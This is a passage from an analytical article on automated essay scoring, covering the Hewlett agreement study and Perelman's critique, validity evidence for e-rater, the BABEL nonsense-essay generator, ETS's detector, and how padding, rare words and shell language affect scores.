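| 3 | Higher of two | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Higher of two | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Higher of two | 59% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of two | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
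| 7 | Sum of two ratings | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 8 | Sum of two ratings | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The study's results could support both sides of the argument that followed. Pairs of humans had higher exact agreement than the median engine on seven of the nine scores, but the median engine had higher quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) on five.

### What survives of Perelman's critique

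Perelman presented his critique to a conference of writing teachers in March 2013 and later called on the researchers to consider retracting the study. His most important objection is that the study compared each human rater with the other human, but compared the engines with the official score, which on most essay sets drew on both humans' marks.

On sets 3 to 6 the official score was the higher of the two ratings, which favours software. If an essay is on the border between 3 and 4, and each rater is equally likely to give it either score, the two raters will agree half the time, but the higher of their scores will be a 4 three times out of four. An engine that always gives such essays a 4 will therefore match the official score 75% of the time, even though it judges them no better than the raters do.

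Perelman is right about this, so the engines' lead on sets 5 and 6 means little. On sets 3 and 4, the raters still outperformed the median engine even though the rule disadvantaged them.

A related problem affects sets 1, 7 and 8, where the official score was the sum of two raters' marks. The raters' errors partly cancel in the sum, so it is easier to predict than one person's mark. If a third rater and the original two all correlate with each other at r, the third rater's correlation with the sum should be r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2). This comes to an estimated 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68 for the three sets. The median engine's correlations were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. On these sets, the typical engine did about as well as another human would have, which is less than the QWK column suggests but still close to what Shermis claimed.

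Exact agreement on the same three sets is misleading in the opposite direction because the engines had to match a sum on a scale with about twice as many points as the one each rater used. On set 1, the raters gave marks from 1 to 6, but the engines had to predict totals from 2 to 12. Perelman did not take this into account. Out of nine scores, he counted six on which pairs of humans had better exact agreement than the best engine. Three of the six come from these sets, so the fair count is three.

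Set 2 gives the cleanest comparison because its official score was the first rater's. The state used the second rater only to check reliability, so the second rater and the engines can all be compared against the same person's scores. The second rater beat every engine on both scores, by exact agreement and by QWK. The human correlation for 2A is 0.80 in both Perelman's summary table and Shermis's published data, though another of Perelman's tables gives 0.73, which would put an engine slightly ahead. Set 2 also used a traditional persuasive essay, which is much closer to the GRE's issue task than a paragraph about airships is.

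Perelman also objected that much of the material was not essay writing. On five of the eight prompts, the average answer was between 99 and 173 words long, and the scoring guides for sets 3 to 6 gave credit for understanding a text but not for the quality of the prose. This objection also holds, because agreement on those sets may be useful but cannot support a claim about marking essays. Perelman (2016), in *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith*, accepted that software appears to score the content of very short answers fairly accurately. Shermis was more cautious and wrote that short-answer scoring needed significant further development before states could rely on it.

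Perelman also complained that the organisers had removed all paragraph breaks from the answers, which made it impossible to judge how paragraphs held together. If this affected the results, it probably put the engines at a disadvantage, so the complaint weakens his own case.

The study did not test for statistical significance. It reported 405 figures (five statistics for each of nine engines on nine scores), and Perelman argued that some were bound to look impressive by chance. This is a good reason to distrust claims about the best engine on a given set, although it matters much less for the medians. Perelman also found that 28 of the engines' 81 QWK values fell below 0.70, the minimum that ETS uses, compared with one of the nine values for pairs of humans.

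When Inside Higher Ed asked Shermis to respond in March 2013, he said that the criticisms mostly did not make sense and that his critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had run no regression analysis. The vendors had let him test their software on the condition that he not run one, and according to Perelman, the original paper did not disclose this restriction. Shermis added that others were free to take the analysis further. His team later released the raw scores of seven of the nine engines, and he published a reply disputing that the higher-of-two rule made much difference.

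The best independent check seems to be a 2016 analysis of the Hewlett data by Bennett and Zhang, cited in Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017). According to Perelman, they found that the human raters had been more reliable than the engines. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, which sold one of those engines, so its researchers had no obvious motive to reach that conclusion.

Shermis narrowed his claims in the 2014 journal version of the study. He wrote that the technology could "consistently replicate the resolved scores of human raters", and he added a long list of limitations. He advised the states to use the best engines as a second reader where the stakes were high and perhaps as the first reader where they were low, pending more studies of validity. The results are good enough for those uses, but they do not support the headlines of 2012, because the engines did worse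 than a human in the one comparison where both had the same target.

Simplified versions of the result still circulated. In 2015 Australia's curriculum authority, which was considering software for its national school tests, reported that every engine in the Hewlett study had agreed with human markers better than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman checked this claim for the weakest entrant, MetaMetrics' engine, by comparing four statistics on each of the nine scores. He found that the engine had done better than the human pairs on only two of the 36 figures, both on set 8.

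Smarter Balanced, a group of 24 American states developing a common exam, had planned in 2010 to have machines grade all of the writing, but by 2013 it expected people to score 40% of the writing section. One of its directors told Inside Higher Ed that the technology had not advanced as fast as the group had hoped.

### Evidence from outside the examination

Even perfect agreement would only have shown that software could reproduce raters' scores. To find out whether the scores measured writing skill, researchers needed evidence of the same people's writing from outside the exam. Powers and colleagues had collected such evidence for the GRE in two earlier studies of more than 2,000 prospective graduate students at 26 colleges and universities. Besides writing GRE essays, the students submitted two papers from their undergraduate courses, reported their grades, and answered questions about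 their writing ability and achievements. Trained essay readers scored the course papers from 1 to 6.

The table gives the correlation between some of these measures and the students' GRE writing scores. It covers the students who wrote one essay of each type, between 721 and 890 of them, depending on the measure.

| Outside measure | One human | Two humans | E-rater | One human and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
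| Coursework, scored by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses that required much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison of own writing with peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reported success with various kinds of writing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Same coursework, professors' grades | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

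The coursework result is the most informative because it concerns writing done under normal conditions. Two human raters' combined scores correlated with coursework at 0.38 and e-rater's at 0.24, a gap far too large to be chance. Part of the humans' advantage comes from using two raters, but a single rater's scores still correlated at 0.31.

All of these correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are unreliable. Powers and colleagues estimated the reliability of the two coursework scores together at 0.57, so even a perfect test of writing skill could have correlated with them at no more than about 0.75 (√0.57). Dividing by that maximum raises the human raters' correlation to about 0.50 and e-rater's to about 0.32, without changing the ratio between them.

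Powers and colleagues emphasised the last column and thought that replacing one of two human raters with e-rater reduced validity only slightly. They were right about grades in writing courses, where a human and e-rater together did nearly as well as two humans. Their view is harder to accept for coursework, where adding e-rater to one human raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.33, while adding a second human raised it to 0.38.

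E-rater's highest scores were especially uninformative about the quality of students' coursework. Of the students human raters placed in the top band, 69% had submitted a typical piece of coursework that earned a 5 or 6, compared with 29% of those e-rater placed there, a lower share than in e-rater's next band down. E-rater's top band had only 20 students, so the 29% figure is imprecise.

The researchers offered several explanations for e-rater's weaker results. Their training sets were smaller than ETS recommended, although e-rater did not clearly do better on the two prompts with enough essays. They also suggested that bunching in e-rater's scores had lowered its correlations and that spreading the scores out would have narrowed the gap. This effect would be small, because stretching scores evenly does not change their correlations, and rescaling could only have recovered detail lost when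 e-rater rounded to whole numbers. The simplest explanation they offered is that e-rater's scores reflected the qualities found in students' other writing less than the raters' scores did.

Other outside evidence was more favorable to the software. In a 1997 study that Powers and colleagues reviewed, Landauer and colleagues compared essay scores with a short-answer test of how well the writers understood their topic. Scores from their program, which used latent semantic analysis, correlated with the test at 0.81, while human raters' scores correlated with it at 0.70. The large GRE evaluation of 2012 likewise found that e-rater's scores generally correlated better than human scores with other parts of the GRE, undergraduate grades and whether English was the examinee's best language. But these measures reflect knowledge, general academic ability or fluency in English more than skill in argument,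 and ETS's evaluation included no measure comparable to the coursework.

### Influences that raters and software share

Powers and colleagues also warned that human and automated scores might both depend partly on features that have little to do with good writing. They thought this was perhaps unlikely, but if it were true, a high correlation could reflect "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation". Their example was essay length, which had been influential in some early programs.

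Some invented numbers show how little agreement can reveal here. Suppose that a rater's scores correlate at 0.8 with writing skill and at 0.5 with essay length, and suppose for simplicity that skill and length are unrelated. Program A's scores correlate at 0.8 with skill and 0.2 with length. Program B's correlate at 0.4 with skill and 0.84 with length. If the rater and the programs have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the sum of the products:

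Program A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74

Program B: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.74

Both programs pass ETS's threshold of 0.70 with the same agreement score, although B mostly measures length. More essays and more raters of the same kind would not distinguish them, but an independent measure of writing skill or a set of long, bad essays would.

The problem appears to be real in the Hewlett data, at least for length. In an analysis by Perelman that the Ohio committee reviewed, word count accounted for as much as 80% of the variation in machine scores on set 5 and just over 60% of the variation in human scores. The committee was not sure this was a defect, because a longer answer usually contains more content, which is a legitimate reason for a higher mark. Powers and colleagues had also left the question open, saying that length might come from developing good ideas in depth or from "extraneous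 palaver"; a correlation with length cannot show which.

Shared influences may also have affected the coursework results. Trained essay readers scored those papers on the same kind of scale as the GRE raters, and their scores correlated with the GRE raters' scores at 0.38. The professors who set the assignments graded the same papers, and their grades correlated with the GRE raters' scores at only 0.16. Professors differ in what they ask for and how strictly they mark, which would lower the correlation regardless of what the GRE measured. But some of the difference could also come from scoring habits that trained essay readers share. If so, even 0.38 overstates how well the exam measured writing.

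Powers and colleagues ended by calling for research into the kinds of essay that e-rater might overrate. They published such a study the following year, inviting people to write essays that it would score wrongly.

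## Essays written or generated to fool the scorer

### ETS's challenge to experts

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) collected essays from people trying to mislead the software, whereas the essays in ETS's agreement studies came from people trying to write well. According to NCTE, the American association of English teachers, the researchers invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software. Twenty-seven people sent in at least one essay, including undergraduates, graduate students, professors of linguistics and some of ETS's assessment staff.

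ETS gave each writer two GRE prompts and a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it searched for. For each prompt, ETS asked for one essay that e-rater would score too high and another that it would score too low, and asked the writer to explain why they expected those scores.

Two trained readers scored the essays with the ordinary GRE scoring guide. They knew the general aim of the study but not what any particular writer had intended. The table compares the results with those the same researchers had published a year earlier for ordinary GRE essays.

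| Pair of scorers | Ordinary essays: exact | Ordinary essays: within one point | Trick essays: exact | Trick essays: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 68% | 99% | 52% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human rater | 48% | 94% | 34% | 65% |

People found the trick essays somewhat harder to score, but the two readers' scores still correlated at 0.82. E-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. These figures are rough because there were only 63 essays, and we cannot use deliberately odd essays to estimate how often e-rater would go wrong in a real examination. The comparison with the readers is still fair, because they marked the same essays without knowing the tricks.

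The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high and 24 too low, and made no prediction about the other nine. Powers and colleagues found that the writers were right about 26 of the 30 but only 10 of the 24. Some of these successes were gaps of only half a point, possible because the average of two readers' scores can end in a half and e-rater's score cannot. With a minimum gap of one point, the writers were right about 20 of the 30 and 6 of the 24. On eight of those 20, e-rater's score was too high by two points or more.

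The most successful trick was to repeat the same set of paragraphs several times. In a slightly less crude version, the writer repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the rest of the sentences. Other writers rambled, missed the point or argued badly, but used complex sentences and words that suited the topic.

Repetition may have worked because version 1 gave extra credit to essays with many arguments. Two arguments whose vocabulary scored 5 each received a combined score of 4, but pasting in four more copies of both, for ten arguments in total, raised the combined score to about 5.5. The score for the whole essay's vocabulary stayed the same because it depended on the proportions of different words, which don't change when everything is copied. The counts of cue words and of verbs like "would" rose fivefold.

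Getting too low a score from e-rater was probably harder than getting too high a score, because a writer had to impress the human readers while avoiding the features that e-rater counted, and good essays tend to have those features. It is difficult to argue a case without subordinate clauses or the word "because". To get too high a score, a writer only had to add such features to a bad essay. E-rater also tended to bunch its scores in the middle, which may have helped these writers, since almost any bad essay would have scored too high even without a trick. But the same tendency should have made it easy to get too low a score for an excellent essay, and most of the writers who tried this failed.

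Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score inaccurately "if used as the sole method of scoring" in high-stakes tests. ETS then added filters for essays that repeated themselves or shared little vocabulary with the prompt. Defenders of automated scoring still had one good reply, that the study's writers were mostly experts who had a description of the software, while examinees were not experts and had no such description.

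### An essay about overpaid teaching assistants

In April 2012, just after the Hewlett results came out, the *New York Times* had Perelman try to fool the commercial scorers. Only ETS let him try, according to Webley's *TIME* article, *Think Computers Can Replace Humans as Test Graders?* Foltz, by then a vice president at Pearson, turned down the newspaper's request because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work", according to Perelman (2020) in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*.

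Perelman's best-known essay responded to a prompt that blamed the rising cost of college on students who demand luxuries such as private bathrooms and gourmet meals. Warnock (2013) reproduced it in full in *TAs are richer than college presidents*. Perelman blamed the pay of teaching assistants instead. He claimed that they earn six times as much as college presidents and receive private jets, that their union is slightly smaller than the secret society of the Jedi Knights, and that Pip, the hero of *Great Expectations*, made his fortune as a teaching assistant. He also included a mangled line from Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* and, in four of the five paragraphs, unrelated passages from a satire on the five-paragraph school essay.

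E-rater gave the essay a 6, the highest possible score, which was not surprising given what the software measured. The essay is a little over 700 words long, with a thesis at the end of its first paragraph, numbered reasons and a last paragraph that begins "In conclusion". Perelman used words such as "myriad", "plethora" and "remuneration", and misused "egregious". Most of the sentences are grammatical, and many contain words related to the topic. But the essay's claims are absurd and its paragraphs wander off the subject. E-rater had no feature that tested whether claims made sense, and it did not test well for digressions.

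Perelman told the *Times* that raising a score was not hard once a writer understood e-rater's biases. He said the software gave higher scores for long essays, long paragraphs, long words, and the words "however" and "moreover", but not for sentences that began with "and" or "or". ETS replied that it used e-rater together with human readers.

A single essay by Perelman, a career writing teacher, could not show much about students. In *BABEL Generator*, a web page about his next project, he called his early attempts "unsystematic" and complained that defenders of automated scoring kept replying that experts could fool the machines but students could not. He decided to test this claim with an essay-generating program, which was less intelligent than any student.

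### How BABEL writes an essay

In 2014, Perelman built an essay-writing program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They built it over four weekly meetings, relying mainly on Attali and Burstein's paper describing e-rater's features.

BABEL generates an essay of about 500 words from one to three keywords typed in by a user. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) reported in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that it uses the Dada Engine, software that produces random text from a grammar, which is a set of sentence patterns with gaps and lists of the words that can fill each gap. The patterns are easy to spot when comparing essays on different topics. Samples about holidays, careers and education all say that something "has not, and in all likelihood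 never will be" one thing or another.

This method gives an essay most of what e-rater counts. The patterns keep the grammar mostly correct and supply phrases that link sentences, while the word lists supply long, rare words and synonyms for the keywords. Because the program fills the gaps at random, the essay has no argument and usually no meaning. Given the keyword "privacy", BABEL produced the sentence "Humankind will always subjugate privateness."

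MY Access, a classroom product based on Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric, gave the privacy essay 5.4 out of 6, including strong marks for "focus and meaning". The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported the score, and *Computer Writer Vs. Computer Grader* (2014), a post on the teacher's blog Curmudgucation, repeated it. Perelman's team also tested e-rater, LightSide, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online-course provider edX. He wrote that all four engines gave BABEL's essays high scores, although his 2020 article gives details only for e-rater. The team could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, the best-known engine that compares essays by meaning.

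Perelman described the trial as a reversed Turing test. In Turing's test, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Here the scoring software was the judge, and it had to tell human essays from gibberish. Perelman reasoned that if the engines consistently gave gibberish high scores, then whatever they measured was not essential to human communication, and students could learn to get high scores in the same way. The first conclusion is too strong, because a high score for gibberish shows only that correct grammar and a large vocabulary are not enough for good writing, and they could still be necessary. The second is a prediction about students, which a test using computer-generated gibberish cannot confirm.

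### Thirty-eight essays on the GRE practice site

By 2014 Perelman no longer had research access to e-rater. He said ETS would grant it only if ETS could review his publications and remove references to its products, which he regarded as censorship. His team instead became customers of Score It Now, a paid ETS practice site where anyone could write the GRE's two essays and have e-rater score them.

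The site accepted up to 1,000 words, about twice BABEL's usual output, so the team generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. E-rater scored 38 essays, half on issue tasks and half on argument tasks. It gave 16 of them a 6, 18 a 5 and four a 4. It rejected another essay, of 1,071 words, with a warning that the essay was too long to score accurately.

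Perelman published the word count of every essay, which makes it possible to sort the scores by length.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 essays with the top score were between 950 and 999 words long. None of the essays made sense, so better reasoning cannot explain why the long ones scored about a point and a half higher than the short ones. Length was not the only influence, since two 998-word essays on the same prompt received a 5 and a 6. Although the trial was not a controlled experiment, it comes close to the test that agreement studies lacked, which is to score a set of long, bad essays.

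Perelman traced the effect to e-rater's measures of organisation and development. He wrongly thought ETS used "discourse elements" to mean paragraphs, but the error makes little difference to his argument because the two measures together still account for most of the word count.

The essays also averaged nearly the same score on the issue task, which asked for an opinion, as on the argument task (5.4 and 5.3), even though the argument essays identified no flaws in the reasoning they were meant to criticise. The site returned comments from the GRE's scoring guide along with its scores, and one nonsense essay was praised for "connecting ideas logically".

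### The case for the defence

ETS had a strong reply. Candidates cannot run BABEL in an examination room, and Cahill and colleagues thought students were unlikely to write such incoherent text there unaided. E-rater was the only marker on the practice site, but in the real GRE a person also reads every essay, and would presumably give one of BABEL's a 0 or a 1. The gap between the two scores would send the essay to another human grader, a procedure that Andreas Oranje, a vice president at ETS, described to Scott (2020) in *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*. ETS would then normally discard e-rater's 6.

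Another defence of the software rests on the agreement studies. Downes, in *Writing Instructor, Skeptical of Automated Grading, Pits Machine vs. Machine*, a comment on the *Chronicle*'s story, pointed out that both sides could be right, because software may reward gibberish and still reproduce human marks on the papers that students actually write. BABEL does not lower e-rater's correlation with human raters on ordinary GRE essays, but that correlation gives no assurance about essays unlike the ones ETS used to calculate it.

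Readers of the *Chronicle* argued that a student able to fake an essay so well would be showing a mastery of writing. BABEL counts against this argument, because four people wrote the program in a month and it can fake essays without any mastery of writing. The teacher who writes Curmudgucation responded differently. He wrote that his high school had brought nearly all its students up to the required standard on the state writing test by teaching them to fill the page, write neatly, indent clearly, repeat the prompt and use big words whether or not they knew what the words meant. This is one teacher's unchecked recollection. If it is accurate, it counts against human raters too, because people presumably marked a test that rewarded neat handwriting.

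### ETS's detector

Cahill and Flor, who worked at ETS, and Chodorow, a long-standing collaborator on e-rater, began by repeating Perelman's experiment on a far larger scale. They drew 100 prompts at random, 20 for each of five essay tasks, from the 434 in use on three high-stakes examinations. They chose keywords for each prompt by hand and used BABEL to generate at least 1,000 essays on it, well over 100,000 in all. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and none of them triggered an advisory flag. A 2016 version with added measures of coherence and grammar scored many of them lower, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were "still much higher than deserved".

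They then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays from the dozen or so measurements that e-rater already made of every essay, such as grammatical errors and word length. The classifier was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from examples and takes a majority vote among them. The data consisted of about 109,000 BABEL essays and 97,000 real ones. The researchers chose real essays with e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays, so the classifier could not succeed just by separating high scores from low. They trained it on 80% of the essays and tested it on the other 41,260, all of which it classified correctly.

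Telling the two groups of essays apart turned out to be easy, because BABEL takes some features of writing to extremes. Cahill and colleagues compared the groups on each measurement, using a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution of values and 1 when their values do not overlap. Vocabulary rarity scored 1.00 on all five tasks. Word length scored at least 0.97, and the general measure of grammar scored about the same. Spelling and punctuation hardly distinguished the groups, with values between 0.21 and 0.37.

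The measurements e-rater used to give these essays high scores were also enough to identify them as abnormal. If rare words raise the weighted total, then a vocabulary rarer than any student's raises it further, and the formula doesn't flag impossible values. The classifier uses the same measurements to determine whether an essay looks like one a student wrote.

A detector also has to avoid flagging honest candidates. The researchers ran theirs on 434,656 real essays and it flagged 90, about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had already judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1 and given the remaining one a 2, so almost no candidates would have lost a good mark to a false alarm. The next table shows the flags by task and the scores that the 2016 version of e-rater gave BABEL's essays, which Perelman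 read from the paper's charts. ETS did not name the examinations, but Perelman took them to be the GRE, a test for prospective teachers and TOEFL.

| Task | E-rater's scores for BABEL essays, 2016 | Real essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission: opinion | Mostly 4, the rest 3 | 1 of 70,874 |
| Graduate admission: critique of an argument | Mostly 3, the rest 4 | 1 of 71,023 |
| Teacher candidates: opinion | About three-quarters 5, the rest mostly 4 | 0 of 10,749 |
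| English proficiency: opinion | Mostly 4 | 12 of 142,888 |
| English proficiency: comparison of two sources | Almost all 5 | 76 of 139,122 |

The last row shows the most damaging result. That task requires candidates to explain how two texts relate, and the 2016 version of e-rater had a new feature that measured how well an essay used its sources. BABEL was given only keywords from the prompt, yet its essays' scores did not fall.

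Most of the flagged essays also came from that task. Cahill and colleagues printed one that reads as if someone had replaced the words of a stock answer with synonyms from a thesaurus. The "reading" section becomes a "perusing" section, and "as follows" becomes "as takes after". Unlike BABEL's essays, it is also full of spelling mistakes. The candidate may have memorised the text, in which case the detector caught a human attempt at gaming.

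The classifier scored perfectly on the test set, but BABEL had generated every nonsense essay in it, using the same prompts and patterns as in the training set. The result therefore shows that the classifier can recognise BABEL's essays. The researchers did not test it on nonsense from any other source. They acknowledged that BABEL was an extreme case, easier to catch than an essay with a little nonsense mixed in, and wrote that developers would never think of every trick and had to rely partly on outsiders to find them.

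They also tried a more general measure, lexical cohesion, which is the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. Another program had estimated these similarities from 100 billion words of news text. A student writing about snow will probably mention cold and winter, while BABEL might put snow next to gluttony. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the task that compared sources, the two groups overlapped a good deal. Cohesion doesn't depend on BABEL's particular habits, but it measures only whether words belong together. Perelman's 2012 essay, which kept returning to colleges, dormitories and teaching assistants, might well have passed.

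ETS planned to build the classifier into e-rater. A flagged essay would go to a human reader, or receive a 0 where no human was available, as on a practice site. In 2019 the technology magazine *Motherboard* submitted two BABEL essays to the GRE practice site, and both got 4s, according to *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms*. The site may not have been running the classifier by then. The 2016 version of e-rater gave such essays similar scores without it.

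### What the nonsense essays prove

Perelman dismissed the detector as "a solution in search of a problem". He agreed with ETS that no student could use BABEL in an examination, and argued that nobody needed protection from it because he had built it to expose a weakness in e-rater. That weakness, he said, remained after ETS learned to recognise the program. E-rater still gave nonsense essays middling to high scores before flagging them. He thought the scores would have been higher if ETS had doubled the length of the essays, as his team had. He called on ETS to stop using e-rater on TOEFL and the teachers' test immediately.

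He explained the weakness by comparing it to judging how well read people are from the books in their house. A room lined with books usually means that the owner is well read, but an owner who wants to look well read can buy books by the foot, as decorators do. The books are good evidence only as long as people get them to read.

The evidence supports Perelman on this point, and the best of it comes from ETS. His own 38 essays, on one practice site, could have been a lucky batch. But the experiment by Cahill and colleagues covered five tasks and more than 100,000 essays, and they had no incentive to make e-rater look bad. After that experiment, it is hard to maintain that a high e-rater score alone is evidence that an essay means anything. The detector does not change this, because it removes one source of nonsense and e-rater still scores everything else the same way.

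The implications for real examinations are less clear. Perelman believed that students could use BABEL's methods in moderation, by padding their essays and memorising rare words, and that e-rater would "almost certainly" fail to detect this, but he did not test it with students. ETS's low rate of flags is also weak evidence of how many candidates pad their essays, because the detector was trained on BABEL essays. The human reader is only a partial safeguard, which works only when the two scores are far apart. By 2020, ETS's website stated that when the scores were close, the GRE mark was their average. A candidate whose essay deserved a 3 could therefore gain half a point if padding raised its e-rater score to 4.

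E-rater's formula gives some reason to expect such gains. It adds up separate contributions, so a long word adds about as much to the score of a sensible essay as to that of gibberish. But a candidate can gain less from vocabulary than BABEL can, because BABEL uses rare words throughout, while a candidate can memorise only so many and has to fit them into sentences that make sense. Replacing ten words with ones five letters longer raises the average word length of a 200-word essay by a quarter of a letter. Making an essay longer is easier. A candidate who wants to write 950 words in the GRE's 30 minutes has to type about 32 words a minute without stopping, which is an ordinary typing speed for anyone who doesn't need to pause and think.

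## Length, rare words and memorised text in real examinations

Candidates can write more than they need to, learn impressive words, or memorise passages that fit almost any question, though they cannot run BABEL in an examination room. The effect on their scores depends on the scorer and on whether a person also reads the essay.

### Length and the time limit

Longer essays tend to get higher marks from human raters, and software can depend on length even more than people do. In the Hewlett set that the Ohio committee discussed, length correlated with machine scores at up to about 0.89 and with human scores at about 0.78. In a passage Perelman quotes, Attali and Burstein conceded that a program that scored essays on length alone could agree with raters almost as well as people do, but would clearly not be valid.

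Perelman blamed the short time limit. He compared figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own writing tests at MIT, and found that length mattered less when students had longer to write. The last row of the table comes from Norton's 1990 study of essays for a first-year psychology class.

| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length accounts for | Equivalent correlation |
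|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Perelman thinks students get credit for producing words when they must write at once, with no stated length, on a subject they have hardly thought about. But his figures come from different students, topics and raters, so the rows differ in more than time. A word limit also makes essays more similar in length, which lowers the correlation between length and score whatever the raters value.

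One would also expect the decline if length reflected a real skill. In 25 minutes, the number of words people write depends on how quickly they can think of something to say and put it into sentences. In three days, almost anyone can reach the required length, so length is a weak measure of that skill.

Some figures in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, fit this explanation. E-rater used to flag essays of more than 800 words as too long. When ETS examined the flagged GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, most were between 800 and 1,000 words, and 35% of those on the issue task and 74% of those on the argument task had received a 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. People who can write more than 800 words criticising an argument in 30 minutes are probably good writers, though the length itself may also have impressed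 the raters.

Researchers have to alter essays and score them again to find out how much a weak writer would gain by padding, because these correlations don't measure that.

### Replacing ordinary words with rare ones

*On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) simulated GRE candidates who write their essays as usual, then spend the last few minutes replacing some words with longer and rarer ones. "Construct-irrelevant response strategy" is ETS's term for gaming. The researchers used real essays on eight prompts, four for each task, and the version of e-rater available in November 2009.

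If every candidate used the same fancy words, ETS could easily notice. The researchers therefore compiled 701 possible substitutes and gave each simulated candidate a personal list. They replaced 5% of the words in each essay, or 25 words in a 500-word essay, because even weak candidates could memorise a list of that length. They also matched word endings, so a plural replaced a plural.

Most essays gained nothing. Bejar's chapter *Threats to Score Meaning in Automated Scoring* reports that essays in the lower score categories had a 10–15% chance of gaining a point or more, while higher-scoring essays had a chance of up to almost 30% of losing a point. The best writers had little to gain because 6 is the highest score. Their losses may have come from e-rater's grammar check, which treats unusual pairs of words as probable errors.

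The gain is therefore modest, and a real candidate might get less, because the simulation always used the right form of the word and a weak writer would make mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the vocabulary, and only slightly. Bejar wrote that they had not looked for the best strategy, and that finding it would require a large collection of essays to test strategies on and access to the scoring engine to measure the effect.

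### Combining several tricks

Higgins and Heilman (2014, *Managing What We Can Measure*) proposed a general way to measure how easily people could game a scoring engine, and tried it on open-source engines from the Hewlett short-answer contest. An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*) describes the procedure in detail and gives results for three engines and ten prompts, apparently from the same experiment.

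The method starts with real answers and alters all of them in the same way. The researchers then calculate the "score lift":

score lift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the original answers

The patent describes altering answers by repeating the whole text up to two extra times, adding up to 30 words from the prompt, and adding up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Three settings for repetition, three for prompt words and six for academic words gave 53 combinations, excluding the unaltered answer. For each prompt, the patent reports the combination that raised scores most.

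One engine was much easier to game than the others. The best combination of gaming strategies raised its average score by more than a point on four of the ten prompts. Repeating the answer twice more added only 0.18 of a point on average by itself. Adding random words from the prompt raised scores on all three engines.

These gains are larger than those in the e-rater experiment, but the changes to the text were also larger. The contest answers were so short that 60 extra words could more than double their length, whereas Bejar and colleagues replaced one word in twenty. A human reader would also immediately notice a list of unconnected words. The simulation is most useful as a test for developers. The patent suggests that they could then adjust the engine, for example by flagging answers more than four standard deviations longer than average.

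### Shell passages

A candidate who memorises whole sentences avoids some of these problems, because the sentences are already correct. Testing specialists use the term "shell language" for such text, which looks like a response but would fit almost any question. In one of Bejar's examples, the candidate criticises an argument for assuming that "A is analogous to B in all respects", calls this assumption weak, and adds that A and B have both similarities and differences. This would be an ordinary opening to an analysis if the candidate went on to say what those were, but is empty otherwise.

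Shell language raises e-rater's score directly by making essays longer and supplying the connecting phrases of an organised argument. It could also raise the score indirectly if human raters mistakenly reward it, because e-rater is trained to predict their scores.

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, investigated how shell language affects human raters. They first used a program to detect possible shell language in more than 200,000 GRE essays. Some groups of candidates used it more than others, and it was more common in argument essays than in issue essays. The researchers then chose 96 essays with different amounts of shell language and different scores, and had two very experienced raters rescore them without the usual time pressure. If shell language had fooled the original raters, the essays with the most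 of it should have lost the most points.

The new scores were lower overall, but the researchers found no sign that shell language was the reason. They concluded that GRE raters were trained well enough not to be swayed by shell language, so e-rater had not learned from their scores to overvalue it. The sample is small for such a broad conclusion, and the experienced raters disagreed on about a third of the essays. Even if the conclusion is right, it removes only one of the two threats, because shell language still makes an essay longer.

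### Why e-rater scored some groups differently

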